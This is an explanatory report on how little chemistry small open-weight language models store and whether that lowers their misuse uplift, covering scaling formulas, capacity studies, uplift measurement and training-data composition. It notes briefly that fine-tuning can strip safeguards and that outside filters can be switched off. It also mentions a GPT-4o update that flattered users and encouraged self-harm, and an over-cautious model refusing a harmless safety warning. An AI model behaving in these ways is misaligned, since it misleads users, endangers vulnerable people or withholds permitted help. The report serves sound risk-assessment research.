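# Knowledge gaps in small language models and what they mean for misuse risk

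## Small models, uneven knowledge and misuse uplift

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A small language model can run on a single graphics card of the kind found in a gaming PC or workstation, which in practice means it has roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters. Models of this size do many everyday tasks nearly as well as much larger ones, but they know far less about some technical fields, including chemistry, than about common subjects. Anyone judging the release of such a model therefore has to ask whether its gaps in chemistry make it safer by making it less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

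### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with its input. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units. Training changes these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model's stored knowledge consists of the facts it can give without a document that supplies them. For example, a model can give the boiling point of ethanol from stored knowledge if training left its parameters in a state that makes the right number the likely continuation. Nobody types these facts in, and the model has no separate database to consult.

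Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a model learns to predict the tokens in a collection of text, mostly from the web, that now contains trillions of them. For large models this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

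Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can specialise a model (Bengio and colleagues give the example of radiological images) or change how it behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a graphics chip. This matters for misuse because people other than the developer can do it too.

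### What counts as small, and why people use small models

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a small model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. The Nvidia paper defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, and counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small as of 2025. This hardware-based limit rises as hardware and compression improve, and 30 billion is a reasonable upper end today. Meta's Muse Glimmer, covered in Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (August 2026), has 30 billion parameters.

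The largest model in Gemma 4, Google's family of freely downloadable models, has 31 billion parameters. At the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, it needs about 62 gigabytes of memory. With some overhead, Google puts the requirement at 69.9 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card holds. Rounding every number to 4 bits, a form of compression known as quantisation, reduces this to 17.5 gigabytes, and the model then fits on a gaming card. These figures leave out the memory for the conversation itself. The 12-billion-parameter version needs 6.7 gigabytes at 4 bits and runs on an ordinary laptop.

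The Nvidia paper estimates that serving a model this size, with 7 billion parameters, involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy use and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model can also run locally, which protects privacy and lets it work without a connection. *lm-Meter* (2025), a study of models running on phones and other personal devices, cites health records, financial data and company secrets as information that people don't want to send to an outside server.

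Small models are also good enough for many tasks. In a personal blog post, *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a developer ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a laptop through 87 checks of routine jobs such as calling software tools, pulling data out of sentences and writing short functions. The smallest passed 80 and the largest 84. Size probably mattered so little because most of the prompts included the information needed. Small models seem to do well on harder tests too. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, with about 22 billion parameters, scores 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, listed at 1.8 trillion parameters, scores 31%. Epoch AI cautions that developers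 of small open models are more likely to have tuned them to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

### Open weights

Most of the small models discussed here are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, run them and change them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it over the internet. The developer can therefore monitor for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and fix or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

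None of this works once someone downloads the model. It is then a file on their machine, and the developer does not see what they ask it. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Gemma 4 had passed 150 million downloads when Google published *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a motivated person can still get a copy from someone who kept one. The developer can also release a fix, but nobody has to install it.

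Safeguards offer little more protection. Users can switch off filters that sit outside the model, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. The developer's decisions therefore matter little after release, which makes a property that nobody can remove very attractive.

### Not knowing, refusing and reasoning badly

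A model can fail to give a useful answer to a chemistry question for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, though people tend to assume that is the cause.

A small model may have no information in its parameters about, for example, the melting point of an obscure dye. When asked for it, the model often gives a plausible but false number as though it knew the answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't. This is confabulation, though many papers call it "hallucination".

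A model may also have the knowledge but refuse to share it. For example, an over-cautious model may refuse to explain why nobody should mix two common cleaning products, although the warning is on the bottles and was certainly in its pretraining data. The developer trained the model to refuse after it had already learned this information.

A small model may instead know the facts but reason badly with them. For example, two litres of a half-molar solution of table salt contain one mole of salt, which weighs 58.4 grams. A model can recall the weight of a mole and still make a mistake when multiplying the volume by the concentration.

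Refusals, weak reasoning and missing knowledge need to be distinguished because they have different remedies. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal. Weak reasoning sometimes improves when the model works for longer. In the laptop test, letting the smallest Gemma write notes to itself before answering raised its score on arithmetic and logic from 7 of 12 to 9, with no further training. Twelve questions is a tiny sample, but the improvement is in the expected direction. A fact missing from the parameters has to come from another source, such as a document, a search engine or new training data. A raw chemistry score combines the effects of all three problems, but only missing knowledge belongs in an estimate of what the model does not know.

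### The domain gap

Small models do worse than large ones at nearly everything, so a small model's poor chemistry score is not yet evidence of anything special about chemistry. Nor is it enough that the model scores lower in chemistry than in general knowledge, since the chemistry test may just be harder. The domain gap deals with both problems by comparing two comparisons. It takes the small model's shortfall against a larger model in chemistry and subtracts the same pair's shortfall in general knowledge:

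domain gap = (larger − small, in chemistry) − (larger − small, in general knowledge)

The scores below are invented, and serve only to show the calculation.

| Invented scores (% correct) | General knowledge | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| Small model | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Shortfall of the small model | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Domain gap | n/a | 20 | 0 |

The small model scores 45 in both physics and chemistry. In physics it trails the larger model by 15 points, the same gap as in general knowledge, so the physics test was hard for both models and there is no domain gap. In chemistry it trails by 35 points, and the extra 20 points are the domain gap.

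One limit of the domain gap that matters for misuse is that it is relative. It depends on which larger model is chosen for comparison, and it can stay the same while both models learn more chemistry. A would-be misuser cares only about how much chemistry the model knows. If small models reach the general level of the previous year's best ones, a small model with a large domain gap could still know more chemistry than a large model that people worried about some years earlier. The domain gap helps show whether a shortfall is specific to a field, which is a starting point for asking what causes it, but the absolute level of knowledge needs to be assessed separately.

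### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other sources available to them, which serve as the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. To measure it, the paper calls for at least three conditions: people working with search engines and other ordinary resources, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The uplift is the difference in results between the two groups of people. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

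A model's test score does not measure uplift, because it only shows how well the model answers questions by itself. Uplift also depends on the person using the model, who may misunderstand a correct answer or spot a wrong one, and on what that person could have found without it.

How the difference is expressed also affects the conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. If 20 in 100 people complete a harmless laboratory-planning task with a search engine, and 30 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the gain is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If the numbers are 1 and 5 instead, the gain is only 4 points but the ratio is 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and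 they treat that as a separate warning because the model has made something previously impossible possible. Both measures are useful for assessing rare and catastrophic harms.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, a comparison with no human baseline.

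Uplift studies usually compare people using the model with people who have internet access but no AI. Decisions about open-weight releases more often depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By that standard, every model already in circulation makes the next one look less risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can still add up to a large increase.

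### From little knowledge to little risk

A developer might argue that releasing this model adds little risk. An untrained person who wants to misuse chemistry needs technical knowledge, and the model has little chemistry knowledge to pass on. By this argument, that person would end up about where they would have been without the model.

The argument is especially appealing for open-weight models. Others can remove the refusals, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, so a lack of knowledge looks like the only safeguard that remains. Bengio and colleagues themselves acknowledge that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Some developers have cited low knowledge when explaining their release decisions.

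But the inference is a chain, and it needs every link.

1. **The gap is real.** The low score has to come from missing knowledge. If refusals or clumsy reasoning account for much of it, the model holds more chemistry than the test found, and somebody else may get it out.
2. **The gap lasts.** Whoever downloads the model can connect it to a search engine, give it a textbook to read, or fine-tune it on chemistry. A gap that an afternoon's work closes is worth little as a safeguard. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to vary just these conditions, along with the user's practice with the model.
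3. **The gap affects what people can do.** Perhaps the would-be misuser is short of something other than facts, such as hands-on skill, materials or a workable plan. Then missing facts may make no difference, and a model with poor chemistry might still help with the planning. It could also go the other way, with confident wrong answers leaving people worse off than if they had never asked.
4. **No better source is at hand.** If a larger open-weight model or a good library will supply the same chemistry, the small model's ignorance does not hold anyone back. The release may still add little risk, but the credit then belongs to the baseline and not to the gap.

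If a link breaks, low knowledge is not enough to show that a model is safe, and the developer needs other evidence. The broken link does not itself show that the model is dangerous. The second and fourth links also depend on tools and models that appear after release, which a test on release day cannot capture. Since nobody can recall the weights, these two links must hold for as long as people keep copies.

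## Estimating the gap from model size and training data

Anyone can form a rough expectation of what a small model knows before testing it, based mainly on how many parameters the model has and how often its pretraining data mention the subject. The parameter count of an open-weight model is public, but developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders have to use a stand-in, such as the size of the scientific literature on the subject. Formulas that combine the two quantities are now good enough to show whether a low score was to be expected from a model of that size, but they are much worse at predicting what a particular model knows.

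### Why small models lose rare facts first

When concepts are ranked by how often texts mention them, the counts follow a power law, with the concept at rank k mentioned in proportion to 1/k^α. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) puts α at 1.23 for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works. At that value, the top concept is mentioned about 4,900 times as often as the thousandth.

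Each time a fact occurs in the pretraining data, it moves the model's parameters in roughly the same direction. If the fact occurs in only five documents rather than thousands, training on other documents in between can erase the effect. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same things as each trivia question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count in models of up to 176 billion parameters. It also gave evidence that the link was causal, and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. The models are out of date, but later work has confirmed the pattern.

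Stored facts also interfere with one another. A language model represents each concept as a direction in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and it has far more concepts than dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, and retrieving one concept weakly activates many others. In a space with N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N. Smith and colleagues propose that a model recalls a fact when the strength of its trace, which grows with how often the fact occurred in training, exceeds this background noise. A larger model has more dimensions and less noise, so it can recall facts that were just too faint for a smaller model.

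Suppose the strength of a trace is proportional to the concept's frequency, and the number of usable dimensions is proportional to the parameter count P. The noise then falls as 1/√P, while frequency falls with rank k as 1/k^1.23, so the rank of the rarest concept the model can still recall grows as P^0.41. A model with ten times the parameters can therefore recall about two and a half times as many concepts, and the additional ones are all rarer. Smith and colleagues cannot check these assumptions individually, and they offer the account only as motivation for the formula they fit. But their data do fit the prediction that larger models recall rarer concepts. Among the papers that models cited correctly, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

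Failure to store facts is mainly a problem in small models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether models could supply the answer when the original passage was cut off just before it. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters gave no evidence of having stored 85% of the facts. The figure was 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 2 to 5% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The largest models more often store a fact but fail to produce it when asked, and longer reasoning can sometimes fix this. The difference between popular and rare pages was also much wider for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters than for the largest models.

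### How much a parameter can hold

Several groups have tried to measure directly how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with six attributes such as birth date and employer. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must hold to reach its measured accuracy. They found that models stored 2 bits per parameter, a figure that barely changed with the model's width, depth or design. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

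So on paper a small model has room for every chemistry textbook in English. It does not get there because 2 bits per parameter takes favourable training:

- **Repetition.** The model has to meet each fact about 1,000 times. At 100 encounters, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter.
- **Clean data.** When only one training token in eight carried useful facts, and the model met each fact 100 times, capacity for those facts fell 20-fold. At 1,000 encounters the loss was only 1.3-fold. Marking the useful text with a label, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.
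- **Precision.** Rounding the parameters to 8 bits cost nothing. Rounding to 4 bits, which is how many people fit a model on a gaming card, reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. These models were full, and one with room to spare may lose less.

The first two conditions hurt rare facts most. A common fact gets its thousand encounters even in messy web text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much each model helped to compress the strings. Total savings rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Their figure is probably higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits because it includes partial information about a string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that a model could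 state. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues and got only about 0.8 bits, but it describes its numbers as the storage its models achieved, not as an upper limit. The figure depends on the training set-up, and anything between about 1 and 4 bits is defensible.

The range matters less than it seems because pretraining data far exceed any of these capacities. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised specific passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they kept less of each passage and learned more general patterns. General patterns help predict the next token far more often than a fact like the boiling point of an obscure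 solvent does.

In all these measurements, capacity grows in proportion to model size, but theory suggests that models could do far better. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Kajitsuka and Sato proved in 2025 that the number of parameters a transformer needs to store N facts grows only about as fast as √N. A model twice as large could therefore hold roughly four times as many facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier results with this proof in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* and suspected that the earlier experiments had fallen short because of poor training. They trained tiny models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched thoroughly for the best training settings. For each of 11 collections, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest model that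 got everything right.

The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and fewer than 5,000 parameters in the model's processing layers were enough for the largest collection. Tuning only the two settings that earlier studies had tuned removed the advantage, and the number of parameters needed then grew faster than the number of facts.

The count of 5,000 leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't show that a small model can hold vastly more than previously thought. Every person or place in this experiment was its own vocabulary item, so the table grew along with the facts and made up 99% of the largest model. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter in the six largest collections, with signs of levelling off, which is about the same as Allen-Zhu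 and Li's figure.

The square-root law also can't apply to models as people actually run them. A parameter stored in 8 bits holds at most 8 bits of information, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, and random facts can't be compressed. At a fixed precision, the number of random facts a model can hold therefore can't grow faster than its size, whereas the square-root law requires each parameter to carry more bits as the collection of facts grows. An 8-bit model could store at most four times the measured 2 bits per parameter. Getting even part of that increase would take something like the 40,000 repetitions that Basareh and colleagues used, and web text doesn't repeat a rare fact nearly that often.

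### Predicting recall from size and literature

Capacity figures show how much a model could store, but not which facts. Smith and colleagues address that by measuring recall on topics with very different amounts of published work. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and got 8,913 to check. The topics came from economics, education, energy, environmental science, health and political science, but not chemistry. They ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

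An automatic checker compared each field of a reference with scholarly databases. It gave credit for a correct title, author list, year, journal and identifier, and subtracted credit for any field that conflicted with the databases. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Recall quality is the product of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1. The checker agreed with 94.4% of 301 human ratings and never passed a fake reference as real. One of the five authors co-founded the company that makes the checker, so the other four carried out the comparison with human ratings.

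The formula comes from a subset of 16 models, all of them dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. They have between 1 and 405 billion parameters and belong to four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Across their 384 combinations of model and topic, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the parameter count, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues do not give the unit of P. It has to be billions. With the raw count, the formula gives nearly perfect recall even to the model with 1 billion parameters, which actually scored 0.08. With billions, it gives 0.91 for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on climate change, and the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90.

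For a topic with a million works, about as many as there are on climate change, and a model with 8 billion parameters, the logarithms are 6 for the works and 0.90 for the parameters. The sum is then 1.34 + 2.76 − 5.19 = −1.09, and its sigmoid is 0.25. For a topic with a thousand works, slightly fewer than there are on insecticide-treated bed nets, the result for the same model is 0.08.

| Parameters | Predicted recall, 1,000,000 works | Predicted recall, 1,000 works |
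|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 30 billion | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 |

To score 0.5, a model needs about 44 billion parameters on the well-covered topic and about 375 billion on the sparse one. In general, a topic with a tenth as much literature takes about twice the parameters for the same recall. For a very sparse topic with 32 works, Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion, but either figure is more than 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

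The small model looks worse than the large one at handling sparse topics if we compare ratios, but not if we compare differences in points. The model with 8 billion parameters recalls about three times as much on the well-covered topic as on the sparse one, while the model with 405 billion recalls only 1.6 times as much. The difference in points is 17 for the small model and about 30 for the large one, because the small model recalls little even on the well-covered topic.

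If the sparse topic stands in for chemistry and the well-covered one for general knowledge, the domain gap is negative, because the large model leads the small one by 43 points on the sparse topic and by 56 on the well-covered one. A small model can therefore know almost nothing about a subject without showing any domain gap in points, because the larger model doesn't know much about it either.

Converting quality q to odds, q/(1 − q), avoids this. Under the formula, ten times the parameters multiply the odds by about 4.4 on every topic. The formula therefore has no domain gap in odds, which makes it a useful baseline. If a small model's odds trail a larger model's by a bigger factor in chemistry than in other subjects, the smaller amount of chemistry literature does not explain the difference. Another cause, such as what the small model's developer left out of the training data, may be responsible.

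The formula accounts for 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the literature count adds nearly 18 percentage points. Within a single model family, the fit against size is much tighter, at 74 to 94%, although some families include only three models.

At the bottom of the curve, models seem to fill in a template with common names rather than misremember real papers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which the checker could confirm 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

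### Facts have not become cheaper to store

Small models are improving quickly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether their stored knowledge is improving too, using 1,400 questions on facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the year a particular museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity by checking which of six models of increasing size could answer them. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The fit is tighter than Smith and colleagues' partly because Li predicts one average score per model, while Smith and colleagues predict each topic separately from ten references.

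Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. According to the densing law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that were true of stored facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, roughly what a model gains by growing 1.8 times larger, so slow progress is possible. But the data exclude progress near the pace seen in reasoning, where Li found a gain of about 2 points a month at a fixed size on graduate-level science questions.

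Epoch AI found that models that run on a gaming card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but it used the kind of tests on which scores improve fast at a fixed model size. Li argues that skills such as reasoning are procedures, which better training can make more compact, while a fact such as a founding year takes up the same number of bits however good the training is. A small model can therefore outperform the large models of an earlier year on science questions that need reasoning and still know far fewer obscure facts than they did. Models that run on a gaming card should gain knowledge mainly when the cards can hold more parameters.

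Two outside researchers checked the first version of Li's study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, to be ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code scored models differently from the way the paper described. Li had used test scores to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models, and these problems inflated the estimates. With corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted much of the criticism, dropped 89 questions and simplified the scoring. The figures above come from this revised version.

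The part that failed doesn't matter for small open-weight models, because their sizes are public. In the post, the link between size and knowledge and the lack of a trend over time both held up, even when the two researchers controlled for developer and model family. One remaining weakness is that Li scores a refusal as a lack of knowledge, so the score may understate what a cautious model has learned.

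### What distillation and mixture-of-experts designs change

Many small models learn from a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, rather than learning only from the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose a text contains the year in which a minor dye works opened. Ordinary training pushes the student towards that year alone, but if the teacher gives the right year a probability of only 5%, distillation trains the student to give it about 5% too.

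*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) measured this effect with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. It sorted facts into five groups by how uncertain the teacher was about them. When the teacher was more uncertain, the training signal on the correct token was weaker, and the student's recall fell further behind that of ordinary training. Distillation therefore works worst for the facts that a small model is already likely to miss. A developer could instead have the teacher write many documents that restate chosen rare facts. Based on the results on repetition, this should help, but only with the chosen facts.

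A distilled model's general scores can also mislead. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, argues that a student can keep the teacher's headline score while losing other abilities, and that developers should measure and justify these losses. Matching the teacher on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence that a small model also matches its knowledge of chemistry.

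The word "small" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The active parameter count is therefore much smaller than the total, and it largely determines how fast the model runs. The total matters more for stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time. In Li's data, total size explained 67% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models and active size 41%, though the LessWrong post notes that the contrast partly reflects the narrow range of active sizes. Total size was only a modestly better predictor when measured by typical prediction error.

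Anyone who applies the formula of Smith and colleagues to a mixture-of-experts model should therefore enter its total parameter count and expect a result somewhat below the formula's estimate. In their test, Qwen3 with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active scored 0.195, while dense Qwen3 models scored 0.227 with 14 billion parameters and 0.285 with 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts version recalled a little less than a dense model half its size, but far more than one would expect of a dense model with 3 billion parameters.

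### How the estimate goes wrong

The count of scholarly works is a proxy for training data that outsiders cannot see. A subject may have a large literature that publishers keep behind paywalls, or a small one that many websites discuss. The count also mixes two effects, since additional papers on a topic both repeat known facts and add new ones for a model to remember.

Even a perfect count of mentions of a topic would not show how often texts state a given fact about it. Li compared what models knew about places and institutions with how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most prominent ones, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but very few say when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals'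 prominence suggested, probably because every citation of an article repeats details of the journal. In chemistry, a model may therefore easily get the name and common uses of a well-known compound right but not know a measurement that only a few papers report.

Smith and colleagues tested only references, which follow a fixed format and may be unusually common in training data. Nobody has tested whether the same curve holds for quantities, procedures or the properties of compounds. The models also chose which ten references to give, so a model could score well by giving the best-known papers on a topic, even if it would fail on a paper that someone else picked. The scores therefore probably overstate what every model knows, especially on broad topics with many famous papers.

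The study is also correlational. Developers tend to train larger models on more data and with more care, and Smith and colleagues could not change how often a fact occurred while holding size constant. Allen-Zhu and Li could, and their experiments support an effect in the same direction, but they used invented biographies instead of real text. The 384 combinations are not independent either, because each model appears 24 times and each topic 16 times, so the true uncertainty on the coefficients is larger than the reported errors.

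The largest errors come from differences between model families. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.322 and 0.054. That Llama model did about as well as Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and much better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with 15 times as many parameters, which scored 0.136. Llama 3.1 and 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.607 and 0.446, so the choices a developer makes after settling on a size matter too.

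Given that last comparison, a reasonable rule is to assume a model may behave as though it were up to four times larger or smaller than it is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted recall of 0.08 on a topic with a thousand works then becomes a range from 0.03 to 0.17, and the predicted 0.25 on a topic with a million works becomes a range from 0.12 to 0.45. The model would recall little about the smaller topic anywhere in its range. On the larger topic, it might recall anywhere from an eighth to nearly half of what it should, and only a test of the model itself can show how much.

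## Why chemistry is hard to learn from web text

Smith and colleagues' formula represents a subject by its number of scholarly works. That number is a poor guide for chemistry because chemists record much of their knowledge in drawings, tables and databases, while a language model learns from running text. Chemistry text is also modestly scarcer than text in some neighbouring fields, but this hardly affects coverage of the best-known facts.

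### What a document count misses

Chemists usually draw the compounds in a paper, number the drawings, and then write about "compound 3". Software that extracts the text discards the drawings. The model then reads that compound 3 melted at a certain temperature, but nothing in the text identifies compound 3.

Chemical measurements are mostly stored in tables and databases. A row might contain a name and four numbers, whose meaning depends on column headers that the extraction software may have lost. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChemPile* that developers can't train a language model on a database such as PubChem, a public catalogue of molecules, until someone who knows chemistry has written templates that turn each row into a sentence. They add that the information on one question is often scattered across several datasets, and that collections extracted from patents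 have their own biases.

Paywalls also limit how much chemistry text is available. Amiri, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Lit2Vec*, built a chemistry collection from an open catalogue of about 200 million publications, 18.6 million of which it labels as chemistry. They found an abstract for 46.5% of these and the full text for only 5.8%. After licence checks they kept 582,683 papers, about 3% of those labelled chemistry. Paywalls seem to affect chemistry about as much as other fields, since the whole catalogue has abstracts for about half of all publications and full text for nearly 5%.

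Developers are also getting better at using papers that exist only as PDF files. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes a pool of 240 billion tokens that software extracted from scientific PDFs, but the training stage that drew on this pool used only 5 billion of them.

Access to the full text may not help a small model much anyway. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters without scientific books or papers, though the web pages they used probably included plenty about science. They then continued training for 600 billion tokens, half from scientific books and papers. With the raw text, the models did about as well as models that had continued on the general mixture. Using a larger model to clean up the text raised the average score by 0.38 points. Also using one to rewrite the papers, spelling out skipped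 steps and explaining jargon, brought the total gain to 1.36 points.

The processed text helped much more on questions drawn from scientific books and papers that the models had not seen. The smaller model scored 5.6 points higher than with general text, and the larger one 8.4 points higher. These results cover all the sciences together, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for chemistry alone. If they carry over to chemistry, a token from a journal article helps a small model much less than a token from a textbook, and a count of works does not capture this difference.

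### How much chemistry a model reads

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used small classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by both topic and format. A news article about a film, for example, counts under entertainment and under news. They also measured how the share of each topic and format changes when a developer keeps only the pages that score highest on FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational value.

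| Share of tokens (%) | Web text | After the educational filter |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Topic: politics | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 |
| Topic: software development | about 2 | 3.6 |
| Format: personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 |
| Format: news article | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Format: structured data, such as tables | 2.1 | 2.8 |

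The science row covers every science, and mathematics too. The largest categories are similar in other corpora. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), entertainment and home and hobbies lead with just over 10% each. None of these breakdowns includes a figure for chemistry. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which labels 24 trillion tokens of web text by subject, puts mathematics below 0.5% of Common Crawl. It mentions chemistry only as an example of a corpus that is slow to assemble, because the labelled examples needed to train a classifier to find the pages are scarce.

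A rough estimate of chemistry's share is still possible. *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) counted the academic-style pages in Nemotron-CC, another large web corpus. Medicine had 216 billion tokens, computer science 139 billion, mathematics 13 billion, and a single category for the remaining sciences and engineering 304 billion. This last category is about 7% of the corpus, which has about 4.4 trillion tokens according to Qin and colleagues. Chemistry is very unlikely to be more than a quarter of the category, which also includes physics, biology and engineering. That would put chemistry below 2% of the corpus, and 1% seems a fair guess.

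According to Google's *gemma-3-270m* model card, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and the one with 27 billion on 14 trillion. If 1% of that was chemistry, they trained on about 20 billion and 140 billion tokens of it. Google does not publish the mix, so the true figures could easily be half or double these. Even so, 20 billion tokens is as much text as more than 200,000 books of the average length in Qin and colleagues' collection, far more than any chemist reads. The small model's training data contains plenty of chemistry, but it doesn't repeat any one uncommon fact often enough for the model to learn it.

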